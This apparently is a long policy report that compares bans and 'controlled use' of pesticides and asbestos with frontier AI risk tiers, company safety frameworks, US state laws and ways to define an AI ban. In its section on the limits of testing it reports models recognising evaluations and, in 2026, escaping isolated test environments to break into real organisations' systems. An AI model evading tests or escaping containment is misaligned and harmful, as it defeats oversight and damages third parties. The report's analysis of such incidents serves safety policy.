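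The containers made no clear difference. Over three years, villages with containers had 293 cases of intentional pesticide poisoning, fatal or not, per 100,000 person-years, compared with 318 in the other villages. The adjusted ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.08. This interval allows for a reduction of up to a fifth but excludes the one-third reduction that Pearson and colleagues designed the trial to detect.

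Households leaving the containers unlocked may not fully explain the trial's result. At the end of the trial, 61% of the households surveyed in the container villages were storing pesticides and 53% were locking them away at least sometimes, so most of those who needed a lock were using one at least occasionally. The containers were also no more effective in the first year than in the third. Occasional locking may not be enough, or a lock may offer little protection when the household has the key.

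Two things limit the comparison between the trial and the bans. The studies of bans counted deaths, while the trial counted all poisonings and had too few deaths to measure an effect on deaths alone. The trial also began in 2011, when Sri Lanka's bans were taking full effect in both groups of villages, so it tested storage in addition to the bans. Storage might have had a larger or smaller effect without them.

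The same five researchers, including Knipe, worked on the Sri Lankan ban study, the storage trial and Rubbo and colleagues' review, so their findings are not independent. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a separate team, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), examined 20 earlier reviews and similarly concluded that bans on highly hazardous pesticides reduced suicide rates. They rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality, but gave Lim and colleagues' review a moderate-to-high rating.

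### The case for controlled use of asbestos

Asbestos is a group of cheap, durable, fibrous minerals that manufacturers have used in roofing, pipes, insulation and brakes. People who inhale the fibres can develop lung cancer or mesothelioma, a usually fatal cancer of the lining around the lungs or abdomen. These cancers often appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. Nearly all the asbestos on sale today is chrysotile, or white asbestos.

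The asbestos industry argues that chrysotile should stay legal under "controlled use". The International Chrysotile Association (2013) maintains that modern high-density products pose no significant risk to workers or the public when properly controlled and used. *Prevention of Asbestos-Related Disease in Countries Currently Using Asbestos* (Marsili, Terracini and colleagues, 2016) sets out the four main arguments for controlled use: chrysotile is less potent than other kinds of asbestos, cement or resin holds the fibres in place, substitutes can also cause disease, and employers can keep exposure low.

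Governments are still weighing whether to ban chrysotile asbestos or allow its controlled use. In the United States, an appeals court overturned an earlier ban in 1991, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced a new ban on continuing chrysotile uses in March 2024. IERF (2026) told the agency in an August 2026 report that no evidence shows controlled chrysotile use to be an "unreasonable risk", the legal test for restricting it. Malaysia is reviewing a phase-out. A letter in the Malaysian news outlet Malaysiakini argued that an International Labour Organization convention on asbestos explicitly allows controlled use. BWI (2026), an international federation of construction unions, called controlled use a "deadly myth" and accused the industry of derailing a Malaysian ban in 2014.

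The industry is partly right that chrysotile is less potent than other types of asbestos. In 2009 the International Agency for Research on Cancer found considerable evidence that chrysotile is less likely to cause mesothelioma, but it could not draw a firm conclusion about lung cancer, and it classed every type as a known human carcinogen. A later study of Chinese miners and textile workers, who were exposed almost entirely to chrysotile, found that lung cancer deaths rose with cumulative exposure. Lower potency could justify a less strict exposure limit, but it is not evidence that employers will comply with that limit.

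Opponents of controlled use also overstate the argument that asbestos has no known safe level of exposure. The Asbestos and Silica Safety and Eradication Agency's *Chrysotile Asbestos Fact Sheet*, from the Australian government, rejects controlled use for this reason. But even without a safe threshold, a very low exposure might carry a very small risk, and regulators accept small risks from many carcinogens. The amount of asbestos people breathe in when the law requires controls matters more.

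### Whether asbestos controls held

In some workplaces where people handled asbestos, exposure fell or averaged below the legal limit. *Trends in Airborne Chrysotile Asbestos Fibre Concentrations in Asbestos Cement Manufacturing Factories* found that workers' exposure declined in two Zimbabwean cement factories between 1996 and 2016, though overexposure was more common in one than the other. *Evaluation of Airborne Asbestos Concentrations* measured asbestos levels while mechanics serviced crane brakes and clutches, and found averages below the US limit for a working shift. Marsili and colleagues describe a Brazilian study in which lung abnormalities among chrysotile miners and millers became less common as exposure fell, although researchers had not followed the most recent recruits for long.

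Exposure is much harder to control after the product leaves the factory. Builders saw and drill asbestos cement, which releases the fibres bound in it. Studies in Iran and Colombia found high exposure among car mechanics, partly because manufacturers sold brake linings separately from their supports, so mechanics had to work on the linings by hand before fitting them. Factory inspections also cannot protect workers who demolish buildings decades later, and workers who demolished old houses in Tehran had high exposure.

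Governments have also set asbestos rules that left workers at serious risk of cancer even if employers complied fully. According to *Asbestos and disease*, Britain's 1931 regulations covered only certain manufacturers. Its 1969 regulations allowed two fibres per cubic centimetre of air, a limit that officials based on the risk of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Critics at the time argued that this limit would not protect workers from cancer, but several other countries adopted it.

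The World Trade Organization considered controlled use when Canada, then a major asbestos exporter, challenged France's ban. edie's *WTO upholds French asbestos ban* quotes a Canadian minister who said that controlled use achieved the same health protection in Canada. The judges did not accept that this was true of France. IBAS (2016), a group that campaigns for a global ban, quotes the original panel's finding that controlled use was "particularly doubtful" for the building industry and for people doing their own repairs. According to InforMEA's summary of the ruling, the appeal judges agreed in 2001 that France had no reasonably available alternative to a ban.

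That ruling concerned one wealthy country with a capable labour inspectorate. IBAS noted at the time that the panel did not hear evidence from Asia, Africa or Latin America, where uncontrolled use was normal. Controls would probably have looked even less effective there, but a ban might also have looked harder to enforce.

### After the asbestos bans

*Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans* (Allen, Baez and colleagues, 2018) compared changes in economic growth in countries that banned asbestos with changes in countries that had not, and found no statistically significant effect. The method could easily have missed economic damage, because asbestos was such a small part of these economies that a ban could ruin a mining town without affecting the national figures. In Italy, for example, all mining and utilities together made up only 3% of national output before the ban.

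Allen and colleagues therefore also studied Quebec, whose last two asbestos mines closed in 2011. Employment fell from 156,000 to 147,000 in one mining region and from 226,000 to about 219,000 in another, while the rest of Quebec had no similar decline. Employment in both regions recovered within two years. The researchers do not know whether government aid, migration or something else explains the recovery, and regional totals do not show whether the miners found work.

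Countries have also become faster at giving up asbestos. The United Kingdom took 25 years to cut consumption by three-quarters from its 1960 peak, while Chile, whose consumption peaked in 1995, took four years.

The health benefits arrive much more slowly. Allen and colleagues cite evidence that people who started work after a ban have lower rates of mesothelioma than earlier workers had at the same age. But a ban cannot undo past exposure or remove asbestos from existing buildings. Australia's ban took effect at the end of 2003, and the Asbestos and Silica Safety and Eradication Agency (2025) still attributes about 4,000 deaths a year to asbestos. Comparing death rates just before and after a ban would therefore badly underestimate its effect. No study has compared a ban with strictly enforced controls in otherwise similar countries, so the case for asbestos bans relies on evidence about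 exposure.

### Why bans did better

The controls that failed relied on a very large number of people taking care. Each farming household had to keep its pesticide container locked for years, and each builder and mechanic had to limit asbestos dust while working. Many of them did not know about the danger or gained nothing from the extra effort. A ban does not depend on their care once supplies run out.

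Bans were also practical because there were relatively few suppliers to control. Sri Lanka's pesticide regulator could block imports, which is far easier than inspecting farms. By 2013 only six countries produced asbestos, and four of them accounted for 99% of production. Asbestos is also bulky, so it is hard to import unnoticed in the quantities a building industry needs.

Finally, users had less toxic alternatives, so they lost little from the bans. Average rice yields in Sri Lanka rose over the period Knipe and colleagues studied. They might have risen faster without the bans, but Pearson and colleagues, citing earlier research, conclude that the country's pesticide restrictions had "little if any effect" on yields. This result applies only to bans on selected products. When Sri Lanka stopped imports of all synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in 2021, rice harvests fell sharply and the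 government backed down within months.

A World Health Organization workshop in 2005 identified several low-hazard substitutes for asbestos, including cellulose fibres too large to inhale deeply. The Australian agency now says that safe and effective substitutes are possible for every former asbestos product. The industry's warning about dangerous substitutes is still reasonable for particular materials, such as some ceramic fibres.

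Controls depended on many users being careful, which raised their residual share in the comparison rule. The residual share under a ban was lower because supply was concentrated. Good alternatives kept the lost benefit V small and reduced the temptation to break the law.

### Where controls did about as well

Controls have worked better when a few professionals or companies were responsible for them. Finland's licence limited who could buy the insecticide, so it did not rely on every household to store the product safely. Japan's weaker weedkiller needed no action from farmers, although its effect is uncertain without a trend analysis.

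Medicines provide better examples. Lim and colleagues found that deaths from sedatives in Japan fell to 22% of their earlier rate after the government made a group of them prescription-only. In England and Wales, deaths from a common painkiller fell to 60% of their earlier rate after pack sizes were reduced, although Steeg and colleagues describe the evidence on deaths from such limits as mixed. Deaths from another painkiller there fell to 4% after it was withdrawn completely. But banning a medicine also takes it away from patients who need it, so a prescription rule can be the better policy even if it prevents fewer deaths.

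For AI, it therefore matters who operates the safeguards. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, one company can filter requests and update the filter for every user, much as a manufacturer can weaken a pesticide before selling it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, so control depends on each user's restraint. This and the fact that nobody can reverse a release are both reasons for a temporary ban on publishing weights.

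## How well risk tiers work for frontier AI

Risk tiers should have a better chance of working for frontier AI than controls had for pesticides and asbestos, because only a handful of companies operate the safeguards. Nobody can yet compare the harm with and without tiers, as researchers did with and without Sri Lanka's pesticide bans. The available evidence only shows whether the companies set clear thresholds, test for them properly and act on the results.

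### From threshold to release

Company safety frameworks follow roughly the same steps. The company defines a dangerous level of ability, tests each new model for it, decides whether the model has reached it, adds safeguards, and then releases the model or holds it back.

According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets a threshold by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need. It then tests the model with the kinds of tools and computing power a real attacker might add. Because abilities can grow between tests, it also sets an alert threshold. Crossing it means the model may reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment.

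Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the decision to people rather than a fixed test score. Company experts write a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

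The main safeguards are filters, identity checks and account bans, which make it harder for users to misuse the model, and computer security, which makes it harder for anyone to steal the weights and run the model without those filters.

Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a critical level only after an internal body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

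### Help with biological weapons in three frameworks

All three companies have a threshold for models that could help people with modest skills or resources make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's is the High level in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and AI Lab Watch quotes the full wording in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) presents the three thresholds side by side, along with the companies' findings about their own models.

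| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | People or groups with low to medium resources |
| What the help leads to | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats | More expected harm "at severe scale" |
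| Compared with | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| What the company must do | Keep up a set of filters, access controls and security measures | Have sufficient safeguards before release | Approve a safety case before external release |
| Published findings | Provisionally crossed by Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 | GPT-5 treated as High in 2025 | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |

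OpenAI's threshold depends only on what a model can help someone do. Google DeepMind's also depends on how much harm would follow, so its staff have to estimate how many people would try and how often they would succeed. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not the other's. Anterola and colleagues found the same mismatch in the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks.

Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on the baseline. If OpenAI compared each new model with last year's models instead of the tools of 2021, each might look only slightly more helpful, and none would ever cross the threshold.

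Anthropic and OpenAI each have a higher threshold for help with novel weapons. Google DeepMind does not publish one, but in April 2026 it added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

### Checking the thresholds from outside

Anterola and colleagues wanted to turn the companies' wording into common limits that an auditor could check. Their basic measure is expected harm, which is the number of attacks attempted in a year times the chance that each succeeds times the harm a successful attack does. They calculate this with and without help from AI and take the difference.

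For biological weapons, they could not produce a defensible limit. An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a model raises the chance of planning an attack correctly from 20% to 80%, but the practical work still succeeds only 1% of the time. The overall chance rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, which is still small, but the fourfold increase matters a great deal if a successful attack could kill millions of people. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with some of the later stages.

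Cyberattacks were easier to study, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated company network. No model completed all 32 steps of one such simulation until April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. The higher-scoring Mythos Preview triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its list two months earlier.

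The lack of a cyber threshold is a real gap in Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic was arguably the more cautious of the two companies. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held Mythos back for four months. But Anthropic could have released the model without breaking its own policy, and nobody outside the company could have stopped it.

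Anterola and colleagues propose that every company should strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. They phrase this as a statistical test, but in practice a single success in an agreed number of attempts would be enough. Ten attempts would be too few, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten about 60% of the time, and criminals can try far more than ten times.

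A broader assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), is less flattering to all the companies. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so immature science cannot be the only reason for the low scores. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

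The scores measure written promises, not conduct, and the criteria build on a framework that one of the scorers helped propose. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also revised their documents since. Still, one finding bears directly on the companies' promise in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Stelling and colleagues think a company should state the highest probability of a given harm that it will accept. They also think it should tie that limit to measurements, so that a model reaching a certain score requires safeguards of a certain strength, and the company pauses if the safeguards can't reach it. Every company scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Most used words like "severe" and "acceptable", which let a company decide what they meant after seeing the results.

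### Thresholds crossed as a precaution

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards without being sure that a model needed them. Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 4 was provisional, and OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached the High level for biology. OpenAI has kept up the practice, and its *GPT-5.6 August Update* says the company treats its August 2026 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

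That month, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the next level, Critical. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new rules.

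These cases are the best evidence that tiers can work. The companies acted before they had proof, and OpenAI added safeguards when it was unsure. But acting early is fairly easy when the safeguards are filters that don't affect most uses of a model, and stopping development altogether would be a harder test.

### Thresholds rewritten as models approached them

Anthropic's higher threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it acknowledged that many models already did this if the wording was read literally. Anthropic called that reading too literal and concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. A month later, it changed the wording to require that a model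 be able to replace the rare human expertise such a project needs. Anthropic gives the example of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it worries about. That may well be right, since a good textbook could also give "significant help". To an outsider, though, it looks as if the company changed the threshold after finding that its models had crossed it. The policy's public change log at least lets outsiders see the change.

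Something similar happened with the threshold for AI that automates AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had crossed it. Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy, and it revised this threshold again in April and July. Under the July version, AI could make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress was not speeding up.

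The February rewrite also weakened Anthropic's central promise. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now firmly commits to a delay only for models that could automate AI research, and only when it has a clear lead or every close competitor has strong safeguards. It argues that if careful developers pause alone, careless ones will set the pace of AI development.

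The other two companies also take competitors into account. Google DeepMind may treat weak safeguards on a rival's similar model as evidence that its own release adds little risk, and OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system. This reasoning makes sense for each company, but Stelling and colleagues warn that it could let standards fall everywhere at once. By contrast, a legal limit on dust in an asbestos factory does not depend on dust levels in other factories.

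Anthropic has still held models back under the weaker policy. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). CyberScoop describes a six-week delay to a model's release, but Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the six-week delay is to the training of the next model. Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends, though it has given outside evaluators, including the testing organisations METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to that of employees.

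### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have made parts of this system compulsory. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, all three laws require developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state.

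California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that only a state's attorney general can enforce its law, so the public cannot sue under it.

Illinois goes furthest, requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also adds duties on internal whistleblower reporting and stops cities and counties from making their own AI rules.

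None of this puts much pressure on companies to choose demanding thresholds. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, but not for missing a standard common to all companies. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. The Illinois audits should make it harder to ignore a published promise, though auditors checking compliance will probably not assess whether the promise was strong enough.

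The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That would have put a ban at the top of the tiers. The governor signed the bill only on the condition that it be amended, and IAPP's *The new frontier* describes the amended law as neatly aligned with California's, which is mainly about transparency.

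### The limits of testing

Tiers depend on tests, and a model may score low only because the testers' budget was small. In the simulated network attack, giving models ten times as much text to work with improved performance by up to 59%, and Anterola and colleagues report no sign of it levelling off. Models also often recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its safety assessment, the possibility that this happens more often than the company believes.

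Testing frontier models itself proved dangerous in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had reached the internet during cyber tests and broken into the real systems of three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that a Claude model had attacked a real software project during one of its tests. CyberScoop lists Google and Meta among the other companies whose models escaped test environments over the summer.

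Company frameworks mostly treat testing as a safe step before the risky one. Google DeepMind, for example, requires safeguards against misuse of dangerous cyber abilities only before external release, although it has separate rules for some high-risk internal uses. These incidents give regulators good reason to impose duties earlier, starting with proper isolation of the test environment. Anthropic raised one of its internal risk ratings from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

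### What tiers keep that a ban would lose

The main attraction of tiers is that they let useful work continue. Anthropic's publicly available models block most cybersecurity work because attackers could misuse it, but security professionals who pass a check can get past many of these blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, based on the work these professionals do. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, described in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, for developers of defences against pandemics and biological attacks. A ban on the underlying abilities would take them away from defenders too. Vetting will sometimes let in the wrong person, but there are few enough approved users to monitor.

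Companies can also change tiers quickly. OpenAI announced its new controls on Astra the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. His argument is reasonable, but Anthropic used the same flexibility to loosen its promises. A regulator could get most of the benefit by letting companies tighten their thresholds immediately but requiring its approval before they loosen them.

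Finally, tiers produce evidence. Anthropic's own policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic also built an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons filters, with the goal of finding at least as much as the outsiders it pays to do the same job. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the system met this goal. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led directly to Anthropic's search of its own records. Under a strict ban, nobody would learn how well filters stand up to large numbers of real users. However, companies choose much of what they publish, and they often black out the most useful details.

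### How much harm would remain

Under the comparison rule, tiers look good if they leave only a small residual share of the expected harm. For frontier AI, that share depends on how much of the danger comes from developers who follow the tiers, how likely tests are to catch a dangerous ability in time, and how much of the resulting harm the safeguards prevent. If all three figures are 90%, tiers prevent 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the harm, and the residual share is 27%. No one has measured any of the three for a real model, and 90% may be too high.

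Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a figure they borrow from the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, the residual share would have to be about 1.5%. By this rough standard, each of the three figures would need to be around 99.5%.

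That target is probably too strict. The estimate rests on the researchers' assumptions and leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. The laws' $1 billion figure also refers to a single incident, while most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes such as phishing. Excluding those crimes reduces the total to about $18 billion and raises the acceptable residual share to roughly 5.5%, which is still far below 27%.

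Better filters at the leading companies cannot close this gap alone. If a fifth of the harm comes through models with no effective safeguards, at least 20% of it will remain however good those filters are, and more will remain if people blocked by one company switch to an unprotected model. For common cybercrime, managing the risk might still be better than a ban even if a quarter of the harm remains, because the losses are spread out and defenders gain so much from the same abilities. But if a biological attack could kill millions, a quarter of the original probability may be far more than a government can accept. The government would then have reason to forbid release until the developer has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk much further.

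## Defining what is forbidden: use, capability, outcome or input

A government that decides on a ban has to define exactly what it forbids, which can be a use, a capability or property, an outcome, or an input. The choice largely determines who can spot a breach and how early, and how people will try to get around the rule.

| Target of the ban | Chemical example | AI example | When a breach shows | Who can see it | Ways around it |
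|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Asbestos in brake linings | Scraping faces from the internet for recognition databases | When someone sells or uses the product | Customers, victims, inspectors | Relabel the product or sell from abroad |
| Capability or property | Chemicals that are toxic, last for years and build up in living tissue | Models that give substantial help with weapons | After testing | Any good laboratory for chemicals; mainly the developer and its chosen testers for AI | Test weakly or dispute the result |
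| Outcome | A toxic spill into a river | A catastrophe | After the harm | Everyone, though the culprit may be unclear | Hide the cause, or have too little money to pay |
| Input | Ingredients of nerve agents | Very large training runs | Before the dangerous thing exists | Suppliers, customs officers, data centre operators | Use other inputs, or many small amounts |

Most national AI prohibitions so far target uses, which are the easiest to police because outsiders can see them. Companies can still look for loopholes. For example, the EU bans only "untargeted" scraping of facial images, so a company can claim that it chose its targets. Use bans also do little to stop people who work in secret, such as a group planning a biological attack.

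A ban on a capability can apply before anyone misuses that capability, but it needs a reliable test, which is harder to design for an AI model than for a chemical. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, described dangerous models partly as those "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons of mass destruction (quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, 2024). The order avoided having to measure "substantially" by requiring reports based on an input, with a threshold of more than 10^26 operations used to train a model. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that the order used computing power as its trigger even though its reasons concerned effects.

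Outcome bans require the least foresight from regulators. They work well when a factory spills solvent, because its owner can pay for the clean-up and the fine makes other owners more careful. They do not work when the harm leaves no survivors or costs more than anyone can pay.

Input bans act earliest. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which governments prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while the finished model can run on a few, so training is the last stage that outsiders can easily watch. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limits of 10^27 operations in total behind any AI output and 10^20 operations per second while a model runs. Companies could try to evade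 such limits by spreading a training run across many small, unmonitored groups of chips.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines its ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a very broad ban based on the purpose a chemical is intended for. Banning only listed chemicals would not have worked, because many have peaceful uses and a state could always invent a new poison. The Convention also includes a list, which identifies the chemicals subject to verification measures.

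The ban starts from toxic chemicals, which OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* defines as any chemicals that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through their action on life processes. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient used to make one), counts as a chemical weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty names the permitted purposes and leaves the forbidden ones open. A Malaysian government leaflet, DOSH's *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), lists four:

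- peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity, which would include rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

Police may therefore use tear gas to control a riot, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains, in discussing the 2018 attack on Douma, Syria, that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people. The criterion also covers chemicals that nobody had thought of when the treaty was written. The nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning was not on any of the treaty's lists at the time, but using it still breached the treaty.

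Inspectors cannot observe intent, so the treaty requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit its stated purpose, which they can check. Several tonnes of nerve agent, for example, would be too much for testing gas masks, which might plausibly take a few grams. Shells and other devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals also count as chemical weapons, even when stored separately from the chemicals.

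The list consists of three schedules, and OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out what belongs in each:

| | Main reasons for listing | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past use as a weapon, or high potential for such use | Little or none |
| Schedule 2 | Significant risk, for example as a late-stage ingredient of a weapon | Some, but not in large commercial quantities |
| Schedule 3 | Past use as a weapon, or a risk of such use | Possibly in large commercial quantities |

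The schedules determine who must report and accept inspections. States face strict limits on transferring Schedule 1 chemicals, according to a WTO guide. Under the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance, any site that expects to produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year must declare this in advance. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty, notes that checks also extend to some unlisted organic chemicals.

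The annex expressly states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons, so mistakes in the list do much less harm. If a dangerous chemical is missing from the list, making it into a weapon is still illegal. A company that uses a listed chemical for a harmless purpose has to fill in forms but can carry on.

The broad ban would be much weaker without the inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans an entire class of weapons, but *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that it has no formal way to verify compliance and depends mainly on national laws and information-sharing. The Soviet Union joined it in 1975 and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

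### Could an AI law do the same?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for AI because the treaty governs materials and factories that also have civilian uses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues, by contrast, that civilian and military AI are the same technology in different settings, so restricting one while permitting the other is "structurally impossible".

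That objection goes too far, since the chlorine in a shell is also identical to the chlorine in a waterworks. But chemicals and AI models do differ in what inspectors can count. A factory uses up its chlorine, so a large unexplained stock is suspicious. An AI model can help a vaccine researcher and then a poisoner without leaving any surplus to find.

An AI law would therefore need other evidence of purpose. Gupta and Reddie propose treating an AI system as a weapon if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. The second test does not require proof of intent. It would cover a system that can design new pathogens, whatever its developer intended, but not a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining to recognise tanks.

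This test omits the list of permitted purposes that lets the chemical treaty allow useful poisons such as chlorine, which has an objective capability to kill. Gupta and Reddie's examples include systems that find unknown software flaws, which the leading general-purpose models can now do. Unless the law also listed permitted purposes, it would classify those models as weapons even when they were helping a bank repair its own software.

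Regulators could come closer to checking type and quantity by asking whether a developer's conduct fits its stated purpose. Inspectors could look at the training data, safeguards, advertising and customers. A company that trained a customer-service model on methods for growing dangerous viruses would have to explain why. The EU's ban on AI-made sexual images already works partly this way, because it takes account of a provider's safeguards as well as the system's purpose.

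Schedules could then set the inspection duties. Schedule 1 might contain models adapted specifically to design weapons, since such models have almost no lawful use outside defence research. Schedule 2 might contain specialised biological design tools, and Schedule 3 all general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A developer of a Schedule 3 model would have to declare it and admit inspectors, but could still sell it.

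A ban based on purpose would do nothing about AI that causes a disaster nobody intended. Campaigners who worry about losing control of AI expect the developer to have good intentions, or at least ordinary commercial ones, so a law against that danger has to define the forbidden system without relying on anyone's purpose.

### The argument against defining a ban by its outcome

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. People disagree about when a system qualifies, so campaigners sometimes describe the target as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A corporate lawyer criticised this approach in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong.

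The lawyer first argues that a rule triggered by extinction would come too late, because nobody would be left to enforce it. Laws on other serious risks apply before the harm occurs. EU data protection law allows fines for poor security even if no one has broken in, and American export law punishes the unlicensed supply of restricted software regardless of intent.

This argument is slightly unfair to the campaigners, because a ban on systems that *could* cause extinction would apply before the event. But a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular model could cause extinction, and nobody has a test for that. The definition amounts to a capability ban that doesn't specify which capabilities are forbidden.

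The second point answers a question from tsvibt (2024), who asks in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* why fuzzy definitions are a worry when courts use them all the time. The lawyer replies that society can survive a court confusing murder with manslaughter. An AGI ban would also probably follow the EU's AI Act and rely mainly on fines. Companies would then treat it as multinationals treat tax law, keeping just within its wording but defeating most of its purpose.

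The lawyer wants precise thresholds like those in nuclear arms control: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, the post suggests abilities such as replicating autonomously, acquiring resources at scale or deceiving people systematically, though only as illustrations.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. The plutonium and uranium figures are the amounts whose loss inspectors aim to detect, and the missile figures come from voluntary export guidelines. Both sets of figures work more like the chemical schedules than like a definition of what is illegal. "Systematic deception" also has no unit of measurement comparable to the kilogram.

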